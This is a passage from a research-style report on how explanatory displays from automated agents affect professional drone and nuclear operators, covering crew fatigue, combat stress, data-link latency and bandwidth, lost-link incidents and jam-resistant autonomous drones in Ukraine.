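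Jamieson and Skraaning had already criticized the evidence behind the model in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointing out that only four of the 18 pooled studies had any participants who were not students. They compared those four with a nuclear experiment of their own, apparently the same one. The table below gives the results for routine performance on the main task. A value of 1 means that performance rose steadily with more automation, −1 that it fell steadily, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

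| Participants | Setting | Automation and routine performance |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their speciality | Commercial simulator | −0.82 |
| Active-duty military personnel | Laboratory simulator, futuristic scenarios | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity simulator | 0 |
| Airline pilots | Full-scope simulator | 1 |
| Licensed nuclear operators | Full-scope simulator | 0 |

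These results do not support a general rule about professionals, but they are also weak evidence against one. The method ranks conditions by whether they differ significantly, so a study too small to detect a difference contributes a zero. Across all the outcomes Jamieson and Skraaning tabulate, 12 of the 15 entries are zeros and half the cells are empty. Only the study of air traffic controllers has an entry for every outcome, including performance after a failure.

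Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 study was not a proper test of the trade-off, and the published figures partly support that objection. Under the model, automation that improves routine performance also worsens performance when the automation fails. In the nuclear experiment, more automation did not significantly improve routine performance, so it is not surprising that no such loss appeared. A fairer test would need automation that clearly improves routine work, followed by a failure serious enough that the crew must take over.

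The rise in situation awareness is harder to explain away. The effect was large (a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning the amount of automation accounted for 30% of the variation left after removing other measured sources). Automation may have helped because licensed crews have a whole plant to monitor, and an agent that works through the procedure gives them time to do it. A student whose only job is the automated task has nothing else to monitor. If so, automation could also raise the awareness of an operator directing several vehicles, provided the operator spends the freed time watching the vehicles rather than reading explanations.

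Work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports part of the sceptics' case. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two simulator experiments on emergency procedures in a three-person crew in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*. They compared automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that goes ahead unless the operator objects. The second kind did not consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios operators felt more rushed with it, particularly on simpler tasks. Response times improved in some situations. Trust did not differ overall between the two kinds, but people's general disposition to trust automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used and judged it.

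The dispute affects how much transparent displays could help professionals. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, automation harms professionals less than it harms students, so a display meant to reduce that harm has less benefit to offer. If their critics are right, professionals need the help, but the nuclear experiment with a procedure agent did not show that explanatory displays provided it.

### One unreliable drone among several

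Most of these studies involve civilians. Lyons and colleagues, from the US Air Force and two contractors, tested 13 active and retired fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes their experiment, which they published under the title *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*

Earlier laboratory work found that when one of several automated devices proves unreliable, people also trust the reliable ones less. This is called the pull-down effect. In an aircraft formation, a pilot who sees one drone malfunction might stop using three good ones.

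Each pilot flew six scenarios, each with four drones. In four of the scenarios, one drone made errors. The pilots had to watch for unusual behaviour, report it, and pick one drone to strike a target on the ground. They trusted the faulty drone less, but their trust in the others did not drop significantly. The faulty drone also raised their workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting they had different capabilities made no detectable difference. This surprised Lyons, who thought the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the distinction.

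Professionals may well be better than students at distrusting only the drone that fails. Fighter pilots are used to judging other aircraft in a formation, and one bad wingman would not lead them to doubt the rest. But 13 pilots are too few to rule out the possibility that a faulty drone moderately lowers trust in the others. The Western Australian group planned its experiments around an effect size of 0.43. A simple comparison of each pilot's trust with and without a faulty drone present would have had about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Lyons told Dolan that the study had "a pretty small sample size" and needed replication.

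The experiment did not vary how much explanation participants received from the drones, so it is only indirect evidence about transparency. An explanatory display might help people see that a fault is confined to one vehicle. The experiment suggests that this benefit may be smaller for experienced pilots, because they already work this out from the vehicles' behaviour. They can do so only when the fault is visible, as when a drone drifts off course. An agent that chooses a poor route from outdated intelligence may look competent until the vehicle arrives. If one piece of software plans for every vehicle, a fault in it is a reason to doubt them all.

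### What trained students can stand in for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a practical reason to hope that students resemble licensed operators, because operators are hard to recruit in large numbers and their skill makes controlled comparisons difficult. Watkins and colleagues explain that operators can take many different routes to a successful outcome, so two crews given the same emergency may soon face quite different situations.

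The Commission's researchers use an approach they call "equal but different". They simplify the control room and the procedures until a student can manage them, but try to give the student the same kind of mental workload as an operator, at a similar level.

In *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) checked whether this had worked by comparing 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same touchscreen simulator and 12-step scenario. Participants checked instruments, watched for changes and operated controls. The researchers measured workload with questionnaires and recordings of heart rhythm, brain activity and blood flow in the brain.

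Overall workload ratings and physical measures did not differ significantly between the students and these experts. The experts' overall ratings tended to be lower, and they reported lower demands on a few specific scales, such as judging positions. A third group, 30 experts who used an older type of control panel and followed a 69-step emergency procedure, differed from the other experts on most of the general workload ratings. Equipment and scenario may therefore affect workload more than expertise does, at least when the task is simple enough for a student.

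Lin and colleagues concluded that trained novices can serve as models of expert operators for identifying human-factors problems. This is reasonable for workload. If students find monitoring a gauge on a new panel much harder than checking a switch, a designer should investigate without waiting for licensed operators. But even for workload the evidence is limited. Eighteen experts are too few to establish that the groups are the same, and the experts did a task simplified for students, so how the two groups compare on the full job remains unknown.

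The conclusion does not extend to agent transparency without further evidence, because two people can find a task equally tiring and still make different decisions. A student may accept a bad plan because the explanation sounds sensible, while a professional rejects it because no competent planner would choose that route. The opposite could also happen if years of working with reliable equipment have taught the professional not to look for errors. To find out whether students can stand in for operators, researchers would have to give both groups the same right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and compare how much the explanations change each group's decisions.

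The Commission's programme is a sensible model for research on drone control. Its fourth experiment put formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. A former operator on the research team played the crew's senior operator throughout, which kept the sessions similar enough to compare with the earlier ones. Drone researchers could use retired crews, who are easier to recruit than serving ones. They could first use hundreds of students to find the displays worth testing, then use their limited time with the retired crews to test the wrong recommendations that students most often missed.

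## How do fatigue, boredom and combat stress change the use of explanatory displays?

Experiments with retired crews would deal with the problem of inexperience, but they would still not test people eleven hours into a shift. Military researchers have measured how long shifts affect drone crews, and psychologists have measured how explanatory displays affect people in short sessions, but the two lines of work barely overlap. The studies of serving crews described below did not vary how much an agent explained. Sessions in the five experiments compared earlier lasted about three and a half hours at most, including training, and none of the transparency experiments described so far put anyone under real threat. Any claim about how tired or frightened crews use explanations is therefore an inference, although some inferences are safer than others.

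### The working day

In 2005, crews at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada were flying MQ-1 Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan around the clock. Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, studied 28 crew members (12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff). The day shift ran from 6.30 am to 3 pm, the evening shift from 2.30 pm to 11 pm, and the night shift from 10.30 pm to 7 am. Pilots changed shift every one or two weeks, and sensor operators every three months.

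Much of the work was uneventful watching. Two-thirds of the participants rated their boredom as moderate or worse, and pilots were more often bored (92%) than sensor operators (62%). Just over half gave survey answers consistent with shift work sleep disorder, in which working hours cause lasting sleepiness or insomnia. The rate was 7% in a comparison group from AWACS radar aircraft, whose crews also had a demanding schedule. (A survey cannot diagnose the disorder, and 28 volunteers are a small sample, but the gap is very large.)

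The squadron then moved its pilots to monthly rotation, with three days off after every six days of work. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators about a year later and found that fatigue had not fallen (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, 2008). Nearly half were so sleepy that it threatened their work. About 41% said they were moderately or highly likely to fall asleep in the control station during a boring period.

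Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues simulated several other schedules and found none that would work better. They blamed a shortage of people. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, but the Air Force command required 12.

Staffing was still a problem a decade later in a special operations MQ-9 Reaper unit, which had lengthened its shifts from eight hours to 12, with five days on and two off. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, surveyed 72 of the unit's 145 pilots and sensor operators over three days. Pilots called themselves sleepy in 30% of their reports before a mission and 48% of those afterwards. For sensor operators, the figures were 16% and 38%. Some crew members said that by the fourth long shift in a row they arrived already exhausted.

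Because people are in short supply, an agent could affect fatigue more by changing the schedule than by what it displays. If one crew could safely direct three aircraft, a squadron might have enough crews for shorter shifts and more days off. Or it might fly three times as many aircraft and leave its crews as tired as before. A laboratory experiment cannot predict which option a commander would choose.

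### Performance hour by hour

Scheiman and colleagues also asked crews to rate their performance at different points in a flying shift, from −3 (their lowest) to 3 (their highest), with 0 as their average. The table gives the rounded mean ratings from 35 people on each shift.

| Shift | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
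| PM | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

Crews thought they were at their best three hours into a shift, among the times they rated. Most laboratory participants have gone home by then, so even a realistic short experiment misses the later hours, when crews rated themselves lower. These are self-ratings, and people who expect to be tired at the end of a shift will probably rate themselves lower then. About 62% of those who answered an interview question said fatigue was affecting their work. Most of the others said they felt tired but had found ways to cope.

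The Nevada study has more objective measurements, though for shorter shifts. In a ten-minute test before and after work, participants pressed a button whenever numbers appeared on a small screen. After the shift, their average reaction was 10.9% slower and the slowest tenth of their reactions was 17.8% slower. Average reactions slowed most on the night shift. A normal reaction in this test takes roughly a quarter of a second, so the delay itself would rarely matter in a control station, but it is a sign that alertness is failing.

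Mental arithmetic declined less. Accuracy did not change significantly over a shift, but participants gave 5.1% fewer correct answers per minute. If reading slowed to the same extent, an explanation that took 20 seconds to read at the start of a shift would take about 21 seconds at the end. Slow reading is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. The greater concern is that operators may not look at the explanation at all, which neither test measured.

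The most interesting result for display designers came from a simulated flying task. Pilots had 90 seconds to descend 300 feet, speed up by five knots and turn through 90 degrees, changing all three at a constant rate. After a shift, their errors in airspeed nearly tripled, but their errors in altitude and heading did not grow. The display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, so pilots only had to keep those readings on target, while they had to work out for themselves how fast airspeed was changing.

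Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues attributed the difference to this extra mental work. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because a Predator's airspeed is also hard to control in a descent, and only the pilots took this test. If it is right, late in a shift fatigue makes a display more useful if it does a calculation for the operator and less useful if it requires another one.

Explanatory displays can reduce an operator's work or add to it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the fuller display showed how the agent expected environmental conditions to affect each vehicle. Students decided faster with it and rated their workload lower, perhaps because they had less to estimate themselves. This result is the best reason to expect an explanation to help a tired crew. But in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants had to compare the agent's bar graphs with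 symbols on a map to find its mistakes. A tired operator could easily skip this extra work without noticing any immediate loss.

### From the recommendation to the decision

To benefit from an explanation, an operator has to notice the agent's recommendation, look at the explanation, check it against other information, and respond in time. Fatigue can interfere at each step, and a display of reasons is more useful at some steps than at others.

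Noticing depends on vigilance, which fades quickly. Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that people watching for rare events miss more of them, or respond more slowly, after about 20 to 35 minutes. Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues describe a study of US Army drone operators that compared flights of eight to ten hours with three-hour flights. On the long flights, but not the short ones, operators became worse at detecting and recognising targets at night.

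An explanation cannot help an operator who has missed the recommendation it explains, but a sound or a request for a response might. If the agent makes no recommendation and gradually goes wrong while the operator watches, a permanent display of its reasons is one more thing to monitor, and the operator will probably not read it for most of the night.

The usual remedy for fading vigilance is a break, but somebody else then has to take over. In one study of air traffic controllers, nearly half of the errors happened within 30 minutes of a controller starting work at a position, and several military drones have crashed during or because of handovers. For a crew working shifts, explanations may be most useful at handover. The incoming operator does not know why the agent chose the current route, and the outgoing one may be too tired to mention it. A short record of the agent's recent plans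 and reasons could provide that information. This is a guess, but handovers are easy to stage in a simulator, so it could be tested.

Operators who notice a recommendation have to look away from something else to read the reasons for it. In a questionnaire that Scheiman and colleagues gave before missions, both pilots and sensor operators rated themselves better at concentrating on one task than at switching between tasks. In interviews, some said that fatigue caused trouble with multitasking. The researchers did not track eye movements, so the only evidence that fatigue narrowed the operators' attention is what they reported themselves.

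If attention does narrow, an operator will keep watching the camera picture and stop checking the side panels. The nuclear crews who gained nothing from a separate agent display were in a similar position, even though they had not worked a night shift. A few words beside the vehicle on the map are more likely to be read than a paragraph in another window. More text could even do harm. The experimenters in the convoy study thought that showing the age of the report had done so, by encouraging people to defer to the agent.

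### When checking stops paying

Explanations exist to help operators check an agent's work. According to the theories of supervisory monitoring that the 131-student study draws on, people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. Fatigue makes checking more effortful, and operators expect less benefit from checking a reliable agent because they may go weeks without seeing an error. Operators who stop reading explanations under those conditions are being fairly reasonable, which makes the habit hard to train away.

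There is some evidence that people fail to examine explanations closely even in short sessions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that, in its experiment with 193 participants, the fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when the agent was less reliable. When the agent was more reliable, the display did not correct their tendency to accept wrong advice. The researchers suspected that participants had not examined the explanation closely enough. If students stop examining explanations closely within a couple of hours, a crew at the end of a fifth long shift is unlikely to do better.

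Two other experiments by the Western Australian group came closer to a crew's conditions, one by putting participants under time pressure and the other by giving them additional tasks. Both fitted the group's pooled results, in which the fuller display mainly helped people accept right advice and made them more willing to agree. In a separate experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. An explanation that an operator only glances at may therefore be worse than none, because the operator is reassured by seeing it without checking what it says.

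One possible answer is to tell the operator when to make the effort. The 131-student study tested this by labelling each piece of advice as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was lower, students took longer, reported more workload and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also rejected more of the right advice, and the labels brought no net gain. Fuller explanations did not change this pattern, though they might have if the labels had led students to read the reasons. In an earlier study of icing in flight, pilots commonly reported that they simply disagreed with any low-confidence advice.

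A confidence label might still help more on a night shift than it did in these experiments. A student who judges one recommendation after another is already paying attention, so a prompt to pay attention adds less than it would for a drowsy operator. But the label works only if the agent reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong, and it often reports high confidence when making the errors that operators most need to catch.

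When an operator does not respond, the system follows a default. In the convoy experiment, the convoy kept to its original route if a participant had not acknowledged a suggestion within 15 seconds. Other systems go ahead with their plan unless the operator objects. For the 41% of Predator crew who thought they might well doze off, the default could matter more than any explanation, because a sleeping operator cannot use an explanation to make a decision. Waiting for consent is safer when the vehicle can circle harmlessly in the meantime, but not when its current route leads into a storm.

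### Strikes and distress

Drone crews spend long periods watching people and sometimes then help to kill them. They may also watch the aftermath, because their job includes surveying the damage. There are plenty of figures available on how crews feel, but almost none on how they make decisions during a strike.

The largest survey, reported by Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014) in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, drew responses from 1,094 Predator and Reaper crew members, about half of those asked. Of these, 10.7% reported high distress and 1.6% had severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with about 20% and 5% in a 2010 survey of 670 crew members. Crews named too few staff, additional duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their worst sources of stress. Similarly, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on research from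 2009 to 2011 in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots described high operational stress and tied it more often to their schedules than to combat.

The link between schedules and distress is less simple than the crews' answers suggest. Distress roughly halved between the two surveys that Chappelle and colleagues compared, while the share of respondents on evening or night shifts rose from 43% to 82%. The comparison does not rule out night work as a cause, because the surveys reached different people and used different methods (paper forms handed out by visiting researchers, then an anonymous web form). But it does mean that a schedule alone is a poor guide to a crew's distress.

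*The War You Never Leave* (2025) still points to the pace of operations, shift work and constant exposure to imagery as the main sources of crews' moral distress and mental fatigue. It also describes a 2023 review that found guilt, exhaustion and insomnia in people who watch others closely and then take part in killing them. The detailed fatigue figures above are good evidence of what such work can do to people, but they are a poor estimate of how tired crews are today because they come from particular units between 2005 and 2017.

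Combat could make crews use explanations more or less. A crew about to release a weapon has a motive to check, and no laboratory has reproduced that motive with bonus payments. The airline pilots in the NASA study looked harder at risky landings than at safe ones. But a strike also leaves less time and fixes attention on the target. The tired Nevada crews kept their arithmetic accurate by slowing down, which a crew with 30 seconds to decide cannot do. An explanation the crew has already understood, such as a reason for the route that it read ten minutes earlier, may help, but new text at the moment of decision probably adds to its workload.

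The best-known operational example of crews trusting automation too much involves the Patriot air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile that homes in on radar. The crew had very little time to disagree, and waiting could have killed them if the classification had been right. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the system for the US Army, put much of the blame on inadequate crew training and unexamined trust in the automation.

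An explanation might not have saved the aircraft. A display might have listed the target's speed, its descent and the lack of a friendly identification signal as reasons for the classification, and a crew that already believed the system could have taken that list as confirmation. A more useful display would have shown how easily a friendly aircraft could produce the same readings, and the crew would have needed training to know what to do with that doubt. The shootings are evidence about trust and training under threat, but they do not show what a more transparent display would have done, because no crew in the same position had one.

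### Testing crews as they come off shift

The missing experiment could be simple. The Nevada researchers fitted their tests around live combat operations by running them just before and just after work. Their reaction test took ten minutes, long enough for an operator to judge about 20 simulated recommendations at 30 seconds each, some with a bare plan and some with reasons. If five of the 20 were wrong, 40 crew members would produce 200 decisions about wrong advice before their shifts and another 200 afterwards.

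A useful study would measure whether the agent's reasons help operators less at the end of a shift than at the start, which is different from whether tired operators make more mistakes overall. Eye tracking would help explain the result. If tired operators looked at the reasons as often as before but caught fewer errors, a display that did more of the comparison for them might help. If they had stopped looking, designers would do better to improve alerts and what the agent does when nobody responds.

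Testing operators just after they leave the control station, with five wrong recommendations in ten minutes, would still overstate how well the display works. That many errors would keep almost anyone awake, and the operators would know they were in an experiment. A harder test would put a single wrong recommendation in the last hour of a full-length simulated shift. Each crew would then supply only one useful decision per day, which is presumably why researchers prefer to test students in shorter sessions.

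## What can an agent show its operator when the data link is slow, jammed or lost?

The transparency experiments described so far varied what the agent displayed but not the quality of the data link, so the agent's explanations always arrived promptly and in full. Evidence about poor links must therefore come mainly from research on remote piloting and robot swarms and from reporting on the war in Ukraine.

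The effect of a poor link depends on where the agent runs. Software in the control station can compare routes and show its reasons without using the link, although the data behind those reasons may be old. Software on board the vehicle has to send its reasons to the ground over the link, and it keeps making decisions when the link fails.

### From the vehicle to the screen

Near its base, a Predator exchanges commands and sensor data with its control station directly by radio. An Air Force description published by the Federation of American Scientists gives this link's range as about 100 nautical miles. On longer flights, as Thirtyacre explains in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, commands pass through ground networks, up to a satellite and down to the aircraft. Video and readings such as position and speed return the same way.

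Thirtyacre gives a latency of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds in each direction, so up to two seconds can pass before a pilot sees the effect of a command. The lower figure is close to the physical limit, because a radio signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down. SatNews (2009) says take-off and landing crews are stationed near the front because of a two-second delay. A squadron commander in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor* puts the delay at six seconds. The figures may differ because some sources count one direction and others the round trip, or because some include video processing time.

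The delay has since become less of an obstacle. Reaper students now learn to take off and land by satellite, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability*. General Atomics, which makes the aircraft, tested a link through low-orbit satellites in December 2022 and said the link significantly reduced latency (SatNews, *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A*, 2023).

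A one-second delay does the most harm when a person steers by hand. Thirtyacre had 29 experienced fighter pilots fight simulated duels with different delays between their controls and the aircraft. He scored their final positions from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind). In high-speed fights, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4, enough to turn an even fight into a probable loss.

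The same delay matters much less to an operator who takes 20 seconds to choose between two routes. Low bandwidth (little capacity to carry data) and complete breaks in the link are bigger problems for an agent's explanations. Jamming can cause both, since radio noise makes some messages unreadable and may block the rest.

### How old is the position, and how long do the reasons take?

Suppose a vehicle flies at 100 metres per second and reports its position every ten seconds, and the link delays each report by one second. When a report arrives, the vehicle has moved 100 metres since sending it. Just before the next report arrives, the position on the screen is 11 seconds old and can be wrong by 1,100 metres. Halving the delay would cut that error by 50 metres, while reporting twice as often would cut it by 500. If the reports stop, the possible error grows by six kilometres a minute.

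Reasons take up more of the link than positions do. The table assumes a channel that carries 9,600 bits per second and ignores the extra data needed for addressing and error correction. (A byte is eight bits, roughly one letter of plain text.)

| What the vehicles send | Total data | Time on the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Status of 50 vehicles, 100 bytes each | 5,000 bytes | about 4 seconds |
| Reasons from 50 vehicles, 2,000 bytes each | 100,000 bytes | about 83 seconds |
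| Reasons from only the four vehicles that changed plan | 8,000 bytes | about 7 seconds |
| Coded reasons from 50 vehicles, 10 bytes each | 500 bytes | about 0.4 seconds |
| One compressed photograph | 100,000 bytes | about 83 seconds |

Sending full reasons from every vehicle is impractical on this channel. Each vehicle flies more than eight kilometres in 83 seconds, and the first explanation may be obsolete before the last one arrives. Designers can greatly shorten the messages by agreeing on a list of reasons in advance, so that a vehicle sends a short code and the control station turns it back into a sentence. But the codes cover only reasons that someone foresaw, so they may not cover an agent's strangest decisions, which an operator most needs to understand.

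Pictures are harder to send. One photograph takes as long as the written reasons of all 50 vehicles, and video takes far longer. Baghal, in a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, writes that satellite capacity has not kept pace with the data that drones' sensors produce. Participants in the laboratory could often check the agent's reasons against a map or messages, but an operator who receives the code for "road blocked" without a picture of the road cannot check that reason.

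### Flying on without contact

A vehicle with a good data link can leave decisions to its operator. When the link fails, the vehicle has to follow instructions it already has or decide for itself. An onboard agent therefore acts most independently when it is least able to explain its decisions. More bandwidth does not remove this problem, so designers have to give the operator useful information before the link fails or after it returns.

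The US Air Force lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. Air & Space Forces Magazine, relaying a New York Times report on leaked documents, says repeated attempts to regain control failed as the aircraft flew towards Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter from Bagram then shot it down with a missile. The Air Force's official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, reports that the wreck hit a remote mountainside and that nobody on the ground was hurt.

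Military drones are normally programmed to respond to a lost link, for example by flying to a set point and circling there. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* reports that this Reaper did not go into its failsafe mode. Neither that article nor the Air Force's statement describes what the aircraft should have done or how much of its programmed response the crew could see. We therefore do not know whether the crew wrongly expected the aircraft to turn or had no clear expectation.

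Showing the crew the programmed response could have been useful, even though it would not have restored control and the aircraft did not carry out that response. If the crew had known that the aircraft should turn back within a few minutes, and radar showed it flying straight on, they would have had early evidence that the failsafe had failed too.

A silent vehicle's behaviour is harder to interpret when the agent can change its plans. A departure from the expected route might mean a fault, or it might mean that the agent is avoiding a storm, and the two can look the same from the ground. The operator can interpret the behaviour only if there are limits on what the agent may change without permission. For example, the agent might be allowed to change altitude and route inside a marked area but never to leave it. Leaving the area would then be a sign of trouble, even if the agent had a good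 reason.

Crews also need to see the contingency plan early. On 4 September 2017, a Predator crew lost all video and command contact within a minute of taking the controls, according to Airforce Technology. The aircraft had already been flying for about 16 hours. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) adds that the crew could not restore the link, for unknown reasons, and that the aircraft's location remained unknown. A crew that planned to read the lost-link instructions after settling in would have lost contact before reading them.

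### Filling the gap with a prediction

The control station can also calculate what the vehicle is probably doing now. McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, describe an early version for people aiming a drone's camera. With slow feedback, operators tend to make a small movement, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make another. Van Erp and Van Breda laid a computer-drawn grid over the picture and moved it as soon as the operator moved the controls. The grid helped participants track targets better when the camera picture updated slowly.

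Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested a predictive display for controlling a robot swarm. Each of 21 people steered 40 simulated robots in search of targets, once with no delay, once with ten seconds of delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus the predictive display. The display drew a pale shadow where each robot would be by the time the operator could see the effect of a new command.

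Participants found an average of 19.9 targets with no delay, 16.7 with the delay, and 18.9 with the delay and the prediction. The prediction therefore seems to have recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Walker and colleagues concluded that it removed the harm from the delay, because the result with prediction did not differ significantly from the result with no delay. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 21 people. The paper also does not report the more useful comparison, between the delayed display with and without the prediction.

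The delay also led people to issue fewer commands, about 18 compared with 28 without it, because they waited to see what each one did. The longer gaps between commands unexpectedly helped the swarm stay together, since the robots needed time to match direction with their neighbours.

These predictions were fairly easy to make. The robots moved at half a metre per second, so the display had to project their movement at most ten metres ahead, and it treated every robot's heading as constant. Prediction was easier still for the camera grid, because the station already had the operator's latest control inputs. Both displays predicted the consequences of the operator's own commands and did not have to predict decisions that the vehicle made for itself.

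While the link is down, a control station could try to predict the agent's decisions by running a copy of its planning software, which should choose the same route if it has the same data. But a vehicle often replans because it has detected something new, and the copy would not have that information. The display would then show a precise, plausible route that the vehicle had abandoned. It would be safer to mark the predicted route as a guess and show the area where the vehicle could be, which grows with time.

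### Summaries, and how old they are

When bandwidth is low, an agent should instead send less data and choose it carefully. In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues had 25 people direct 30 simulated robots at three bandwidth levels. At the lowest level, only one robot could report at a time. At the middle level, the robots pooled their data, and the operator saw the swarm's average position, its spread, and how much the robots' headings differed. At the highest level, every robot reported its position twice a second.

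Participants performed as well with the summary as with full data, but badly with the least data. The summary showed whether the swarm had settled on a direction, which participants had to check repeatedly. The robots could still communicate freely with each other when participants had only the summary, so the experiment does not show what happens when an enemy jams those links too. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes a related approach in which a few leading robots collect data from their neighbours and pass on a summary.

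An average suits a swarm whose robots all do roughly the same thing, but it is less useful for a team of agents with separate plans, because one vehicle on a disastrous route hardly changes it. A count of the vehicles keeping to their plans, with fuller reasons from the others, would help the operator more. Sending status from 50 vehicles and reasons from four over the channel in the table would take about 11 seconds. This works as long as the agents recognise which of their decisions are unusual.

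Neither swarm experiment tested explanations in the sense of the SAT model. The displays showed what the robots were doing and where they were going, and the robots followed such simple rules that there was little reasoning to explain. The results support sending a good summary of current state and a short-range projection over a poor link, but they don't establish whether an agent's reasoning is worth the bandwidth.

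The operator needs to know how old the displayed information is. On a map, an icon that has stopped updating looks just like a vehicle that has stopped. Sycara (2016) presents a study in which people supervised several robots and dealt with faults as they arose. They took longer to resolve a fault that stopped a robot's position updating on the map than one that froze its video. Some of that difference may come from how hard each fault was to fix, but the result still suggests that the station should warn the operator clearly when the map is out of date.

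A display can warn the operator that data is old by showing a time beside each item or by fading its icon as the data ages. An explanation needs two times, when the agent sent it and when the agent gathered the facts behind it, because a message that arrived two seconds ago can rest on a picture taken an hour earlier. Designers should test these markers before relying on them, since showing a report's age backfired in the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues. A fading icon may avoid this problem because it doesn't give the operator another number to read and weigh.

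### Jammed drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relayed his Business Insider interview in August 2026, describes the common solution. The operator marks a target on the video, and onboard software keeps steering towards it if jamming cuts the video or the command link. Steep dives can also break the connection, because the drone's antenna loses its line of sight to the Starlink satellites.

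In June 2026, Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still flew drones in Ukraine by hand, with neural networks steering the last part of the flight. Trench Art dates large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing ones.

The operator needs little explanation of this kind of autonomy, having chosen the target, knowing what the drone will try to do, and being out of contact for only a few seconds. But once the video is lost, the operator cannot see whether the software is still following the marked truck or has switched to a similar one beside it. No explanation can reach the operator in time to change the outcome, so the time to give a warning is when the operator marks the target. At that point, the display could show how easily the software might confuse the target with something nearby.

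The longer a drone flies without contact, the more it depends on its software. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* repeats Ukraine's account that, in its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, some drones lost their signal, continued along the planned route with the help of AI, and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. A source in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide drones to an area and let them search it on their own, but warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

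*How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes a drone that finds its position by comparing landmarks with stored satellite pictures. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drone can either return home or fly on until the signal comes back. If the jamming also blocks the operator's link, the operator cannot tell which the drone is doing. A rule the operator knows in advance, such as "turn back after five minutes", would help more than an explanation that can't arrive until the link returns.

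Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes some Ukrainian control links that diagnose jamming as it happens and switch channels automatically. An operator who can see the link weakening may be able to confirm the drone's instructions while it can still receive them. The drone could use the same warning to send its current plan before any other data.

Sending more data also carries the risk that the enemy will intercept it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian drone's video that Russian forces had intercepted. An intercepted plan would be worse than an intercepted picture, because it would reveal where the drone was going next. Encryption reduces this danger, but a crew may still prefer a drone that sends less.

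Much of this evidence comes from manufacturers, officials and soldiers, and it mostly concerns whether a drone reaches its target. It shows that both long and short breaks in contact are normal, but provides much less information about how well operators understand what their drones do during these breaks.

### When the link comes back

When contact returns, the operator has to decide quickly whether to let the vehicle continue. Suppose its agent made 20 decisions while out of contact and recorded 2,000 bytes of reasons for each. The full record would take about 33 seconds to send on the 9,600-bit-per-second channel. If jamming had cut off 50 such vehicles, sending all their records over that shared channel would take nearly 28 minutes. The vehicles should therefore first send where they are, what they are about to do and whether they have departed from the agreed plan. The operator can then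 ask for reasons where something looks wrong.

The same order makes sense when a link is failing, since it may fail in one direction first. In May 2015, a Reaper stopped responding to its pilot and went into a sharp descending turn. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft still displayed numerous warnings to its crew for about four minutes, until all contact ended. The investigators blamed a direct or near lightning strike. Four minutes is plenty of time for an agent to send its position, its fault and its intended action, if these do not have to compete with dozens of less important alarms.

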